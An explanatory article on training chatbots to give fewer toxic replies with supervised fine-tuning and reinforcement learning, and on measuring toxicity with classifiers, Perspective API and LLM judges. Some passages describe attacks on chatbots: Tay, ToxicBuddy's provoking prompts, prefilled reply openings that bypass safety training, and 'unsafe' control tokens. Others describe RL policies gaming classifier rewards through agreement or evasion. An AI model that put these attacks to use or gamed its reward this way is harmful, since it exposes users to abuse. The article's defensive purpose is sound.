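# Reducing toxic replies in chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

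## What counts as a toxic reply and why chatbots produce them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Almost all current chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers train the network on very large amounts of human writing. For chatbots, this writing has often included comment threads from public forums, which contain insults and slurs, and the chatbot reproduces some of that language in its replies.

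A toxic reply insults, demeans or threatens somebody, or endorses content that does, judged in the context of the conversation. Developers reduce such replies mainly through two further rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies that someone has chosen as good. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

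Public awareness of the problem dates largely from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours, users got it to post racist and abusive messages, in some cases just by telling it to repeat what they typed, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Later chatbots that had no repeat command also produced toxic replies, because of how developers trained them.

### Explicit, implicit and context-dependent toxicity

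People disagree about what counts as toxic. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser's *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* starts from the definition behind Google's Perspective API, which covers rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to disrupt a discussion. It then distinguishes explicit, implicit and context-dependent toxicity.

Explicit toxicity is plain from the words, as in "You're an idiot." Implicit toxicity contains no insult or slur, and a reader may need some cultural knowledge to recognize it. A mild example is "You're very articulate for someone from that neighbourhood." Context-dependent toxicity comes from how a reply relates to what came before. "Yes, I agree" is harmless after a complaint about the weather but toxic after a claim that immigrants are all thieves. A toxicity classifier (a model that gives a text a toxicity score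 or label) cannot distinguish those two replies if its only input is the reply, because the text is identical.

Profanity is an unreliable sign of a toxic reply. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the habit, as saying, "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." Swearing over a failed task insults nobody, so it falls outside the definition, but a filter built on a word list would catch it. Toxic replies without profanity are also common. For *Just Say No* (2021), Baheti, Sap and colleagues had two language models continue 2,000 Reddit threads and paid crowdworkers to label the results. One of the models was DialoGPT, whose makers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Only 3.35% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of the offensive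 comments by Reddit users.

Human judges also find the boundary hard to draw. Five workers labelled each thread, and their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.42 for offensiveness and 0.22 for whether a comment agreed with an earlier one. Pooled labels were much more reliable than one person's verdict on a single reply. When Baheti and colleagues counted a comment as offensive if at least two of the five workers said so, the result closely matched an in-house annotator's careful labels on a sample of 40 threads.

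### Why imitation produces toxic replies

The first cause is the training objective. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot initially trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. For each example, training makes the network more likely to produce the comment a person wrote, given the comments before it, whether that comment is cruel or kind.

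Taking out the worst text beforehand helps less than one might expect. DialoGPT rarely swore, yet crowdworkers still judged 179 of its 2,000 replies offensive. For GPT-3, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, the count was 389. (These rates are higher than ordinary conversation would give, since the researchers picked half of the threads because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive.)

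Chatbots can also produce toxic replies by copying the user. Xu and colleagues note that their models frequently repeat parts of the user's message, so a slur in the message makes a slur in the reply more likely. Tay had a command for repeating users' words, but language models do this without being told to. Cleaning the training data can make the problem worse, because a model that has never seen offensive language hasn't learned how to answer it and may copy it instead.

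The habit of agreeing with offensive comments is less obvious and harder to filter. In the labelled threads, Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments they replied to, compared with 12.89% of the safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly scroll past it, leaving the replies to those who share its view. A model trained on these threads learns from replies that lean towards agreement, but not from the people who stayed silent, and it has to reply every time. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

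A chatbot trained to be friendly can still agree with offensive comments. BlenderBot had extra training on friendly, empathetic conversations, and two annotators marked only 13.6% of its replies to 250 offensive threads as offensive, the lowest rate of the four chatbots compared. But it agreed with the offensive comment 26.0% of the time, the highest rate of the four, often opening with a phrase such as "I know right?". At least 12.4% of its replies therefore agreed with an offensive comment without being marked offensive themselves. Among Reddit users in the same study, by contrast, 90.7% of replies that agreed with an offensive comment were also offensive. Perhaps a warm "I know right?" reads as sympathy, while Reddit users usually add new abuse when they agree. A study that counts only offensive replies can miss much of the agreement.

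These habits matter most when the user is hostile, and users often are. A study by the company Searchable, quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), found that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words they sent were derogatory. Frustration explains much of this hostility. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, reports that 52% of the hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong answer or a misunderstanding. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture, so training chatbots to refuse more for safety may also provoke more hostility.

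The share of messages that mistreat a chatbot is much smaller than the share of users who do so. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran two automatic detectors over 777,453 English conversations from 2023. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages, but many of those asked for toxic content and were not aimed at the chatbot. After correcting for false alarms, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the chatbot, including attempts to coerce it into breaking its rules. At that rate, a service with a million messages a day would receive about 9,000 such messages. However, the conversations came from a site where people test and compare models, and the researchers warn against treating the rate as typical of everyday use.

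The same study found harassment by users in 0.54% of conversations with one model and 7.21% with another. Most of the difference was already there in the user's first message, before the model had replied, so some chatbots attract more users who write harassing messages. Comparing the toxic replies of two chatbots in live use therefore partly means comparing their users.

Chatbots vary widely in how they respond to such users. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots form relationships, found that the chatbots played along in about 45% of their responses to harassment and roughly 60–70% of their responses to sexual or violent language. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk with people who had posted toxic comments online. Trolling or hostility occurred in 21% of the conversations, and the chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging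 the person to reflect. The two studies cover different systems and users, so they do not isolate the reason for the difference, but they suggest that developers can train or instruct a chatbot not to mirror abuse.

### From filters to training

Developers first dealt with the problem by adding a filter rather than changing the model. In the version Xu and colleagues describe, a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either, the program sends a stock apology or suggests a new subject chosen at random from 1,087 safe topics. Developers can improve such a filter without changing the chatbot. But false alarms spoil harmless conversations, the classifier takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can run it without the filter.

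A second line of work changed the training data. Developers removed comments that a classifier flagged, or all comments by users who were flagged too often. Because a model trained only on clean text responds badly to abuse, they also added hostile messages paired with suitable replies, which is the basic form of SFT. RL came into use in 2019, when Saleh and colleagues used a toxicity classifier's output to train open-domain chatbots. These approaches overlap in time, and many systems combine all of them.

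Methods for controlling a chatbot while it writes have become more refined than filters. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, distinguish methods that lower the probability of risky tokens from methods that adjust the network's internal activity. Their own method changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It makes small random changes to these numbers, has the model write a continuation after each change, and uses a classifier to find which changes lower the toxicity score. It then adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the score, usually for fewer than four rounds, and stops once the score is low enough.

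Filtering replies at run time requires no retraining, even when the model or the definition of toxicity changes, but the chatbot must generate several extra continuations each time a difficult prompt arrives. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also object that run-time safety layers leave the toxic patterns in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). SFT and RL change those weights, so the developer does the work once, in advance, and the chatbot needs no separate filter to get the benefit. However, a developer can fix a filter's mistakes by swapping its classifier, whereas RL that trains on a classifier's mistakes makes them part of the chatbot.

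### One hostile message through both stages

Suppose a user gets a wrong answer and types, "You're as lazy as my foreign neighbours, you useless bot." A model trained only on forum text might insult the user back ("You're the useless one"), agree ("Ha, so true") or reply evasively ("I don't know what you mean"). A better reply would be "Sorry, I got that wrong. Being foreign doesn't make anyone lazy, though. Shall we try again?"

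In SFT, a developer pairs the message with the better reply as a training example. Training adjusts the weights so that each token of the reply becomes more probable, given the message and the tokens before it. This is the same procedure as the original training on forum text, but with better text. The developer repeats it over many examples and hopes that the model will also give better replies to hostile messages outside the set.

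SFT normally comes first because RL can only reinforce replies that the model writes. If the model gives a good reply once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts will include at least one less than 1% of the time. If SFT has raised the chance to one in five, eight attempts will include at least one about 83% of the time.

When RL begins, the developer makes a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and continues training the original. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which means a probability distribution over the possible replies to a prompt. The policy generates replies to the hostile message, and each reply receives a number called the reward. An update then makes high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable.

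What the chatbot learns from reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the reward is computed. Suppose the reward is 1 minus a classifier's toxicity score, using invented scores. "You're the useless one" scores 0.9, so its reward is 0.1. The better reply contains the words "foreign" and "lazy", so it might score 0.2 and get a reward of 0.8. "Ha, so true" looks harmless on its own, so it scores 0.05 and gets a reward of 0.95. Training on these rewards would teach the policy to agree with the user's prejudice. A classifier that also takes the user's message as input might score the agreement at 0.9 and so rank it below the better reply.

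The evasive reply would still get the highest reward, since "I don't know what you mean" is about as harmless as a sentence can be. A policy that learned to send it to everyone would get high rewards but be useless to talk to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. This makes the policy less likely to collapse into a few safe phrases, though it still can.

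The other common source of reward is preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers can train a separate model on many pairs to predict which reply people would choose and use its output as the reward, or they can train the policy on the pairs directly. Someone who reads the whole conversation can choose the better reply over an evasive one, a preference that a toxicity score can't capture.

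## Measuring toxicity before and after training

Whichever reward a developer uses, they test whether training made a chatbot less toxic by comparing replies from before and after training. The developer chooses some prompts, has the original model reply to each one or more times, labels every reply as toxic or not, and calculates the share that are toxic. After training, the developer repeats this with the new model, using the same prompts, settings and labelling method.

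When comparing a chatbot's toxicity before and after training, it is easy to overlook differences in the generation settings. A chatbot picks each token partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual toxicity test, uses a temperature of 0.7, while *Adversarial DPO* (2024), a study of a training method for chatbots, uses 1.2. Both are reasonable choices, but a developer who tests the original model at 1.2 and the trained model at 0.7 can't tell whether a change in toxicity came from the training or the temperature. The length limit also matters, because a 500-token reply has more room for an insult than a 20-token reply.

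### Where the prompts come from

The choice of prompts can affect measured toxicity more than the choice of model. *Adversarial DPO* compares several models on two sets of prompts. One set comes from Blended Skill Talk, a collection of friendly conversations between two people, and no model had a toxicity rate above 0.2% on it. The other consists of 772 prompts from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. On these prompts, the rates ranged from 0.1% to 13.3%. The highest rate came from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on toxic examples. Its rate on the friendly conversations was 0.1%, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

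Friendly conversation is still worth testing, since it is closer to what most users type. Logs of real use are closer still, but published toxicity rates from them need careful reading. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT conversations, reports that at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of the user messages that one classifier flagged, and much of it may insult nobody. The share of replies that are toxic by the definition used here could be far lower than 6.58%.

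The best-known set of prompts is *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing equal numbers from four bands of toxicity as scored by Perspective. They cut each sentence in half. The model receives the first half, about 12 tokens on average, and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and for 48% of the non-toxic ones. Some prompts that looked harmless led every model tested to produce toxic text, including fragments that ended in an opening quotation mark or in "full of".

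The half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts suit autocomplete systems, their intended use, better than chatbots. Chatbot users send whole messages and expect answers, and some of the worst chatbot behavior, such as agreeing with a bigoted remark, only appears in response to what a user says. A model could therefore improve a great deal on RealToxicityPrompts and still agree with bigoted remarks.

Human attackers can find a chatbot's toxic habits because they notice what nearly worked and try again. But attacks that crowdworkers wrote against the original model target its weaknesses, so replaying them after training shows only whether those weaknesses remain. The trained model may have others. A fairer test replays the old prompts and also has people write new attacks against both models, without knowing which is which.

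*Why So Toxic?* (2022) describes ToxicBuddy, a system built on GPT-2 that attacks chatbots by writing harmless-looking messages likely to draw toxic replies. Its messages drew toxic replies 2.70% of the time from one chatbot and 23.87% of the time from another. A filter on the user's side would not have caught any of these messages.

### Who or what labels the replies

People are the obvious judges of whether a reply is insulting, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree so often that several people must label each reply. To compare a model before and after training, the developer should also shuffle the two versions' replies together so that raters can't favour the new one. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) uses human ratings as its main measure and reports classifier scores for consistency with earlier work. Giving priority to human ratings is sensible because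 classifier scores can differ greatly from them after detoxification.

Classifiers take little enough compute to run on every reply, and they score the same reply the same way each time. Their weakness is that developers mostly train them on comments written by people. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents but on 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores dropped from 0.83 to 0.65. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers trained on existing toxicity data performed poorly on real messages from a chatbot's users.

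Classifiers also give different toxicity rates for the same messages, and which one gives the higher rate can depend on whether users or chatbots wrote them. *ShareChat* (2025) applies two common tools, the open classifier Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, to real conversations on five chatbot platforms. Detoxify gave the higher rate for users' messages on four of the platforms, while OpenAI's service gave the higher rate for chatbots' replies, also on four.

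A newer option is the LLM judge, a general-purpose language model given written instructions for labelling replies. It can take the whole conversation as input, so in principle it can recognize toxicity that depends on context. *Adversarial DPO* uses GPT-4 in this way. On 300 of the replies, GPT-4's labels matched those of human raters with an F1 score of 0.776. (F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that people agree with and the share of people's flags that the judge also raises. A perfect score is 1.) That is decent agreement, but some of the measured differences between models are tiny. One trained model had a toxicity rate of 0.1% and another 1.2%, or about one toxic reply against nine on 772 prompts. A few mistakes by the judge could account for a good part of that gap.

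### Turning labels into numbers

The simplest measure is the toxic-reply rate, which is the number of toxic replies divided by the number of replies. Gehman and colleagues introduced two others that focus on a model's worst output. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among k replies to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of k replies has a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher.

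Suppose three replies to one prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three replies to another score 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. One of the six replies is toxic, so the toxic-reply rate is 17%. The highest scores for the two prompts are 0.6 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.45. One of the two prompts drew a toxic reply, so the toxicity probability is 50%.

The toxicity probability grows quickly with the number of attempts. If each reply has a chance p of being toxic, then k replies are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one toxic reply is

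1 − (1 − p)^k

If 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts, the number Gehman and colleagues used, is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. A toxic-reply rate of only 2.6% would be enough to produce GPT-2's 48% on non-toxic prompts if every prompt were equally risky. Scores from tests that use different numbers of attempts can't be compared directly. A chatbot with a 2% rate would score 18% with the 10 attempts of *PolygloToxicityPrompts* and 10% with five.

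The toxicity probability can also mislead because some prompts are much riskier than others. If nine prompts in ten never draw a toxic reply and the tenth draws one a fifth of the time, the average rate is 2% and the toxicity probability over 25 attempts is 10%. If every prompt had the same 2% rate, the toxicity probability would be 40%. A training run could therefore cut it from 40% to 10% by concentrating the toxic replies on fewer prompts, without reducing their number. The measure is useful for a service where users press "regenerate" many times, but the toxic-reply rate should always appear beside it.

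The toxicity probability also levels off as it approaches 100%. Cutting the toxic-reply rate from 20% to 5% lowers the toxicity probability from 99.6% to 72%. The same fourfold cut from 2% to 0.5% lowers it from 40% to 12%.

Small samples are a more ordinary problem. If a trained chatbot gives no toxic replies to 772 adversarial prompts, its true rate could still be well above zero. A model with a rate of 0.39% would give no toxic replies in such a test about one time in twenty (0.9961^772 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 95% standard the test rules out only rates above about 0.4%. When no replies are toxic, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of replies. With one toxic reply among the 772, as with the 0.1% result above, the limit rises to about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs around 3,000 replies, none of them toxic. These should answer 3,000 different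 prompts, because 25 replies to one prompt mostly give information about that prompt.

### How a classifier's mistakes distort the comparison

So far the arithmetic has assumed correct labels. Two numbers describe how far a classifier falls short: its sensitivity, the share of toxic replies that it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If the true toxic-reply rate is p, the share of replies it flags will be

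sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

A classifier's false positives can hide much of a real drop in toxicity. Suppose training cuts toxic replies from 2% to 0.5%, and the classifier has 80% sensitivity and a 4% false-positive rate. Before training, it flags 5.5% of replies (1.6% correctly and 3.9% by mistake). After training, it flags 4.4% (0.4% correctly and 4.0% by mistake). The share of flagged replies falls by only about a fifth, even though toxic replies fell by three quarters, because most of the flags were false alarms, which training did not reduce. After training, only about one flag in eleven marks a toxic reply.

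An old formula from medical testing corrects this distortion. It estimates the true toxic share as (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and it works for any labeller that answers yes or no. Here, it gives (5.52% − 4%) / 0.76 = 2%, the true share.

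To measure the classifier's error rates, people have to label a sample of replies that the classifier has also labelled. When toxic replies are rare, this sample has to be very large. By Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty, estimating the 4% false-positive rate from 200 harmless replies leaves the corrected rate uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise for a rate of 2%. Reducing the uncertainty to half a point would take around 10,000 harmless replies. The change between two models is easier to estimate than either rate, because the false-positive rate cancels out. The true fall here is (5.52 − 4.38) / 0.76 = 1.5 points.

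The classifier's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison only if it makes mistakes at the same rate on both models' replies. Training changes the replies, so it can change that rate too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test with exam questions in which an LLM judge was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

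The same could easily happen with toxicity. The table shows three hypothetical training runs, all evaluated with the classifier above, which starts with 80% sensitivity and a 4% false-positive rate.

| What training did | True rate | Classifier on the new replies | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made toxic replies rarer | 2% → 0.5% | Same error rates | 5.5% → 4.4% |
| Made toxic replies subtler, no rarer | 2% → 2% | Sensitivity falls to 20% | 5.5% → 4.3% |
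| Made toxic replies rarer, but the chatbot now objects to slurs against groups by name | 2% → 0.5% | False-positive rate rises to 6% | 5.5% → 6.4% |

Judged only by the share of replies flagged as toxic, the run that did not reduce toxicity looks slightly better than the one that did, and the last run looks like a failure. No formula can distinguish these outcomes without human labels for replies from both the original and the trained model.

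An easier safeguard is to read every flagged reply, which removes the false alarms. In a test with 1,000 replies, the two models together produce about 100 flagged replies, which take an afternoon to read. To find toxic replies that the classifier missed, people also have to read a random sample of the unflagged replies. Missed replies are rare, so even a large sample may contain few of them.

### A decade of results from one classifier

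Much of the published evidence on toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free tool that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training data in another 29. The reviewers conclude that Perspective API was never fit for the central role it came to play.

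Their first complaint is that Perspective scores a text without context, such as who wrote it, to whom, and in answer to what. It also scores only the first 501 characters, an undocumented limit. A comment under a news article often fits within that limit, but a modern chatbot's reply often runs to several paragraphs, and Perspective would not score an insult in the third.

The score is also hard to interpret. Gehman and colleagues treated it as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated it. The 2026 review objects that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set of texts of which half were toxic, unlike any real collection. This matters because, even with perfect calibration, a score of 0.5 means only that the text is equally typical of toxic and harmless writing. If 2% of replies are toxic, a reply scoring 0.5 has a 2% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 has a chance of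 about 16%. Most studies count everything above 0.5 as toxic, but this is a convention and doesn't measure how many readers would object.

Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time, often without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023. Perspective marked 11,676 prompts as toxic, down from 21,744 in the original scoring from 2020 or earlier, although the text was unchanged. They then rescored the saved output of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity for a detoxification method published only months earlier from 33.2% to 23.6%.

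A before-and-after comparison is highly unreliable if the toxicity scorer changes between the two measurements. A developer who copied the "before" figure from a 2020 paper and scored the "after" replies in 2023 could have reported a large improvement without doing any training. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison, and treating a published figure as out of date if its text isn't available.

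Perspective's scores are also biased. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence named an identity. Later studies found that it disproportionately flagged African-American English, writing by or about LGBTQ people, and slurs that members of a group use about themselves, while it missed hate expressed indirectly. It rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 but its English equivalent 0.97. Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data or how, so outsiders could measure these disparities but couldn't explain them.

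Other services have similar faults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five relied heavily on words for groups, such as "black". They missed coded hate and flagged replies that argued against it. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

This bias skews the comparison predictably. Such a classifier will give lower toxicity scores to a chatbot that learns to avoid any mention of Muslims or gay people, or to stop replying in a user's dialect, and may give higher scores to one that learns to answer "Being foreign doesn't make anyone lazy." Developers can check for this by computing the toxicity rate separately for prompts that mention particular groups or use particular dialects, and having people label at least some of the replies in each set.

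The reviewers' most serious criticism is that the evaluation is circular. Researchers used scores from the Perspective classifier to choose training data, trained models on that data, and then graded the models with Perspective. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic. Insults make up 1.5% of all replies, and Perspective always catches them. Replies that agree with insults make up the other 0.5%, and Perspective never catches them. Training against Perspective removes the insults but triples the rate of agreement, because agreement gets a good score. The measured rate of toxic replies falls from 1.5% to zero, while the true rate falls only from 2% to 1.5%, so two thirds of the measured improvement is an artefact.

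Testing a model with a different classifier from the one used in training helps only if the two make different mistakes. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, released for public competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity. Training against one and testing with the other therefore does not test the model independently. Ratings from people who read the whole conversation come closest to an independent test.

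### What the closure means, and what could replace Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February.

Once Perspective is unavailable, nobody will be able to rerun it to check old results or compare a new chatbot's score with one from 2021. Anyone who used it as the reward in RL won't be able to repeat the training run either. Researchers can still compare old and new chatbots fairly by labeling both sets of replies with a new tool, but only if the earlier studies published their replies and not just the scores.

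Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Developers can use the archive to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective on the same texts. They can't use it to score new replies, and because all its scores date from May to August 2026, it doesn't contain scores from the versions of Perspective used in earlier papers.

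All the ready-made replacements for Perspective have drawbacks. Detoxify is open, and anyone can keep a fixed copy, but besides its ancestry, it covers only seven languages, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but its default model name always points to the latest version, so results may shift without warning, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy along with the text. This makes the definition of toxicity explicit, but two teams using the same model with different policies will measure different things.

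LLM judges may be more accurate than classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had 15 people rate the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, then had ten models rate the same sentences under various instructions and scales. On a typical run, the judges' average differed from the human average by 0.16 points. Perspective's scores, rescaled to match, were 0.82 points too low, and Detoxify's were 1.03 too low. Rescaling is a bit unfair to the classifiers, which estimate whether a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. The sentences also stood alone and were written by another language model, so the study doesn't show how well judges rate a reply in the context of its conversation.

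It does show how much the set-up matters. Changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. No model was reliably the best, and six different ones came first depending on the set-up. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35%, which seems worth the small extra cost.

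Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven LLM labellers with crowdworkers' labels on 1.25 million news comments and five other collections, and found that the LLMs tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. This is a particular problem for chatbots, which address the user all the time. If training teaches a chatbot to answer insults directly ("I can see you're frustrated, but please don't call them that") where it used to change the subject, the judge's false alarms may increase, as in the last row of the table.

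For most developers, the best available option is probably to use a fixed version of an openly available model as the judge, and to give it the whole conversation and the same written instructions before and after training. Its judgments still need to be checked against human labels on replies from both the original and trained models. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues likewise prefer human labels for new evaluations where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

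### What a before-and-after claim must report

A credible claim that training reduced toxicity can be short, as in this example: "We gave both models the same 2,000 adversarial prompts, none used in training, and sampled one reply per prompt from each model at temperature 0.7. Three raters read each reply in its conversation without knowing which model had written it. By majority vote, 40 replies were toxic before training (2.0%, 95% interval 1.4–2.7%) and 10 after (0.5%, 0.2–0.9%)."

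If a classifier or an LLM judge did the labelling, the developer should also give its name and exact version, the date, the threshold or full instructions, and its sensitivity and false-positive rate for each of the two models. It should not be the tool that supplied the reward or filtered the training data, or a closely related one. The developer should also report the toxic-reply rate in ordinary conversation, to show whether toxicity fell for users who aren't attacking the chatbot, and the share of evasive replies, since evasion alone can bring the toxic-reply rate down to zero. The replies should be published, or made available to other researchers on request, so that they can be labelled again once the classifier is no longer available.

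## Supervised fine-tuning on safer replies

The SFT procedure differs little between studies. Most of the effort and disagreement concern which replies the chatbot should imitate.

### The loss and what it leaves out

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one example, the loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen reply:

loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

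Here x is the conversation so far, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the chosen reply, and π is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Suppose the reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the reply's probability becomes 0.24 and the loss falls to 1.4.

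The sum covers only the reply, but the user's message stays in the model's input, so the model can learn to respond to a slur without learning to write one. Developers can leave other text out of the loss in the same way. *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, puts flawed reasoning in the input and computes the loss only on the reasoning and answer that follow.

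The loss depends only on the probability of the good reply, and has no term for the replies the model would otherwise have written. Suppose that when the user from earlier calls the chatbot as lazy as his foreign neighbours, the model gives the good reply 1% of the time and "Ha, so true" 10% of the time. If SFT raises the good reply to 20%, the loss is 1.6, whether "Ha, so true" has disappeared or still comes up 10% of the time. That reply may well have become rarer, because probabilities have to add up to one, but the loss doesn't measure whether it has.

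During SFT, the model also predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens in the example, whereas in a real conversation it continues from what it has just written. If it opens with "Ha, so true", it may be in a position that no training example covered. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites research on a similar weakness in refusals: safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens, so an attacker who can supply the reply's opening words can often get around it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a remedy of putting a short, compliant opening before the refusal in the training examples. For the insulted neighbours, the target reply might be "Ha, so true. Actually, no, being foreign doesn't make anyone lazy."

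### One toxic example under four treatments

Xu and colleagues give an example from training data in which a user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the reply is "I accept that I hate you too." The table shows several options for a developer who finds this exchange. The first three rows follow Xu and colleagues' example, and the last two apply other methods to the same message.

| Treatment | What the model learns to imitate |
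|---|---|
| None | "I accept that I hate you too." |
| Deletion | Nothing, because the example is gone |
| Replacement | A change of subject, ending "How about we talk about Party City?" |
| Control token | The original reply, but with an "unsafe" label added to the input |
| Constructive objection | "That sounds like a rough day. Did somebody upset you? I wouldn't give up on everyone, though." |

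The simplest method is to delete toxic examples from the training data. Xu and colleagues tested two versions of this on a chatbot with 400 million weights, small enough to train from scratch several times. In the first, they removed every example in which a classifier flagged the message or the reply. This kept 70% of the data, and the share of the model's replies to Reddit conversations flagged by a classifier fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. In the second, they removed everything written by authors who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. This kept only 30% of the data, yet the share of flagged replies fell only to 11.1%, because many people who are rarely toxic still write something toxic occasionally.

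Deletion leaves a chatbot unprepared for hostile users because it removes their messages too. The first rule deletes even a kind reply to an insult, since the insult alone triggers the classifier. The training loss then includes no replies to hostile messages, so the chatbot still tends to agree and copy. In a human evaluation by Xu and colleagues, DialoGPT, which was trained on filtered data, gave safe replies to only 52.8% of adversarial conversations, compared with 55.0% for BlenderBot with no safety measures.

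Deletion also makes a model worse at recognizing toxic text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping such text in the original training data but not rewarding the model for predicting the toxic tokens. The model must still predict the harmless tokens that follow, which is hard without some understanding of the toxic ones. Models trained this way became better at recognizing toxic content without producing more toxic replies. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) traces a model's toxicity to particular tokens in its training data and the words around them, rather than to whole documents.

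With control tokens, the developer keeps every training example. A classifier marks each reply as safe or unsafe, the developer adds the matching token to the input, and the model learns which sort of reply goes with which token. When the chatbot is in use, the developer always supplies the "safe" token. In another small model that Xu and colleagues trained, the classifier flagged 16.1% of replies with no token, 6.1% with the "safe" token and 74.4% with the "unsafe" one. The model had learned the distinction, but anyone able to edit the input could use the "unsafe" token to elicit mostly unsafe replies.

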